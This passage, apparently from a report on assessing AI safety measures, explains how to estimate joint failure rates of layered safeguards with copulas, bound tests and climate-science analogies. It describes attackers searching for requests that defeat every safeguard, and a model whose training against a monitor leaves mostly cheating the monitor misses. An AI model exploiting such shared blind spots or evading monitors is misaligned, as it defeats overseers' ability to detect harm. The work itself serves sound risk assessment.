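Monitoring can reveal such changes if it covers joint failures. A company could send 200 known harmful requests through both safeguards every week and investigate if six or more get past both. If the joint failure rate were 1%, this would cause a false alarm in fewer than 2% of weeks. If the rate rose to 4%, each weekly test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the change. The company should also make a new estimate whenever a safeguard's supplier, underlying model or training data changes, without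 waiting for an alarm.

An apparent change in dependence can be due to chance. Bevacqua and colleagues examined how the correlation between summer temperature and rainfall changes in a world 2 °C warmer. The correlation in Central Europe clearly became more negative when averaged over a hundred runs of one climate model, but individual 31-year runs could show a change in either direction. Similarly, a company that compared two small samples of joint failures could conclude that an update had made its safeguards more independent when it had made them less so.

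### Attackers and training find the joint failures

Unlike storms, people look for weaknesses in models, as happened with the credit models. Investors knew which ratings a model would give because Standard & Poor's let them download its software. Two of the people MacKenzie and Spears interviewed had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still earn top ratings. High yields usually mean that investors consider a debt risky, so the search favoured pools whose risks the model missed. According to MacKenzie and Spears, exploiting models that assumed few and weakly correlated defaults helped cause many highly correlated ones.

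Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that all of an AI system's safeguards fail on case *x*. A test on random cases estimates the average of *q*, but an attacker needs only one case where *q* is high.

Independence between safeguards makes joint failures rarer, but it does not protect against an attacker who keeps searching for them. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of harmful request, and two safeguards each fail on 1% of them. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail on about ten kinds, so the joint failure rate on random requests is 0.01%. An attacker who tried kinds at random would need roughly 9,000 attempts to find one of these, and fewer with feedback about which attempts came close. After that, nearly all further requests of the same kind would get through.

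Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a model cheats 1,000 times during training and a monitor catches 900. A second safeguard, which the developer uses only after release, would miss 60 of the 100 cases that the monitor misses. The developer penalises the model whenever the monitor catches it, and this removes 95% of the cheating that the monitor can detect, leaving 45 cases it can detect and 100 it can't.

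| | Before training against the monitor | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of cheating | 1,000 | 145 |
| Monitor misses | 100 (10%) | 100 (69%) |
| Both safeguards miss | 60 (6%) | 60 (41%) |

The model cheats much less, so the training helped. But an assessor who multiplied the new amount of cheating by the old joint miss rate would expect about 9 undetected cases instead of 60. The true number could also rise above 60, because the training rewards successful cheating that the monitor misses.

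An estimate from random test cases therefore applies only when no person or training process is selecting cases according to whether the safeguards fail. Otherwise, even the usual upper bound on the joint failure rate no longer holds. In the example with 100,000 kinds of request, the joint rate cannot exceed 1% on random requests, since each safeguard fails on 1% of them. Attackers change the mix of requests, which changes each safeguard's failure rate, so the joint rate can exceed 1%.

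For attacks, it is more useful to measure the effort needed to defeat the safeguards. The assessor can ask skilled testers to defeat all of them at once, with the feedback a real attacker would get, and report how many attempts and hours the testers needed. If the testers fail, the result shows only that this much effort was not enough. Developers can also keep one monitor out of training and use it only for measurement, so that its miss rate does not rise in the way the table shows.

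### Tests of a dependence model

An AI assessor should fit the dependence model to systems released before a certain date and test it by predicting the joint failures of later ones. A random split is too easy a test because closely related systems end up in both halves. Similarly, climate researchers often fit a method to one period and test it on a later one. Wan and colleagues trained GenFocal on 1980–1999, adjusted its settings on 2000–2009 and reported results for 2010–2019. *Impact of bias nonstationarity* describes a comparison of correction methods calibrated on 1970–1989 and tested on 1998–2017, because a climate model's errors may change as the climate warms.

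A test result need not match the model's prediction exactly. If the model predicts a joint failure rate of 1%, a test with 1,000 new cases should produce about 10 joint failures, but anything from 4 to 17 is compatible with the prediction. Bevacqua and colleagues warn that researchers with short records can reject a good climate model because of a mismatch that arose by chance.

The assessor should fit at least one copula family without tail dependence and two with it, then work out which decision each one supports. If they all support the same decision, the assessor doesn't need to determine which family is right. If they support different decisions, the assessor should report that.

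The choice of baseline affects how similar two models' errors seem, so Jo and colleagues recommend choosing a set of reasonable baselines on theoretical grounds, comparing the results, and looking for the cause of any disagreement. They also recommend varying the group of models, since similar models can look uncorrelated when analysed only with each other, as OpenAI's did. The baseline does not affect the observed joint failure rate, but it does affect explanations of that rate and forecasts for new systems.

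**Calculate bounds that need no dependence assumption.** For failures with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the probability that all of them happen is at least

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *pₙ* – (*n* – 1))

and at most the smallest of the *p*s. Any measured joint rate for a pair can tighten the upper bound, because three safeguards cannot fail together more often than two of them do. An estimate outside the bounds contains a mistake in the arithmetic or the data.

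**A dependence model can be tested on simulated data with a known answer.** Bevacqua and colleagues did this for simultaneous droughts in the five soybean regions, counting a year as a drought if it fell in roughly the driest quarter for that region. They treated the first of their hundred climate model runs as if it were the only record, fitted a vine copula to its soil moisture data, and used it to estimate how often several regions would have a drought in the same year. They could then compare the estimates with the frequencies in all hundred runs.

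The copula model underestimated how often exactly two regions were in drought. The true frequency lay outside the model's 95% confidence interval, which was calculated by simulating and refitting 900 records of the same length. The model may also have overestimated how often four regions were in drought at once. It failed to reproduce some of the frequencies even in the 31 years used to fit it, which may mean that its structure was unsuitable. The test used only one run as the supposed record, so the size and direction of the errors might differ with another. Even so, the confidence interval was misleading because it accounted for the shortness of the record but not for the possibility that the copula had the wrong form.

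The same test takes little effort for AI safeguards. Suppose an assessor simulates three safeguards that each fail in 10% of cases. In 4% of cases a shared blind spot defeats all three, and otherwise they fail independently. The true rate of triple failure is then 4.0%, but a Gaussian copula fitted to the pairs gives 2.7%, and simulating more cases does not correct the error. An assessor who suspects a shared blind spot would therefore know not to use that copula for the triple failure before collecting any real data. Repeating the test with small samples would also show whether the 95% intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

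### Reporting one joint risk

The company in the earlier example has a filter, a monitor and human reviewers that miss 5%, 10% and 20% of harmful requests respectively, and it accepts a joint failure rate of up to 1%. Suppose it now tests the monitor and the reviewers on separate samples of requests that the filter has missed. The monitor misses 30% of its sample and the reviewers miss 35% of theirs. Because the samples were separate, the company does not know how often both miss the same request.

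It does have paired records for three earlier versions of the monitor. In those records, the tetrachoric correlation between the monitor's misses and the reviewers' misses was 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. With a Gaussian copula, these values imply that both would miss 13%, 16% or 21% of the requests that got past the filter. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 10.5%. Multiplying these percentages by the filter's 5% gives the joint rates in the report.

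| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A harmful request gets past the filter, the monitor and the reviewers |
| Central estimate | 0.8% of harmful requests (correlation of 0.4) |
| Range across models | 0.53% (independence after the filter) to 1.05% (correlation of 0.7) |
| Bounds without a dependence assumption | 0% to 1.5% |
| Conditions | Current versions of all three safeguards; requests that nobody has adapted to defeat them |
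| Finding that would change the decision | The monitor and the reviewers both miss more than 20% of the requests that get past the filter |

The central estimate is below the company's limit, but the range extends above it, so the company should not rely on the 0.8% alone. The test in the last row could settle the matter. If the true figure is 16%, sending about 750 requests that got past the filter to both the monitor and the reviewers would give the company an 80% chance of showing that the figure is below 20%. The report should also state the sampling error. If the company measured the 30% on 1,000 requests, the upper bound could be about 0.15 percentage points higher or lower.

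A wide range can still be useful. If the company's limit were 2%, the bounds alone would be enough and it could skip the copula. An estimate stops being useful when its range includes the limit and no feasible test would narrow it. A range nearly as wide as the bounds is also a warning, because it means the assessor has learned almost nothing beyond the rates of the individual failures.

Suppose one plausible model puts the probability of a catastrophic failure at one in a million and another puts it at one in a thousand, while the acceptable limit is one in 100,000. As with copula families, publishing both figures and the assumption that makes them differ is better than publishing an average. The company can then choose a safeguard that keeps the risk within the limit under both models, or act as if the higher figure were true until it has evidence against it.
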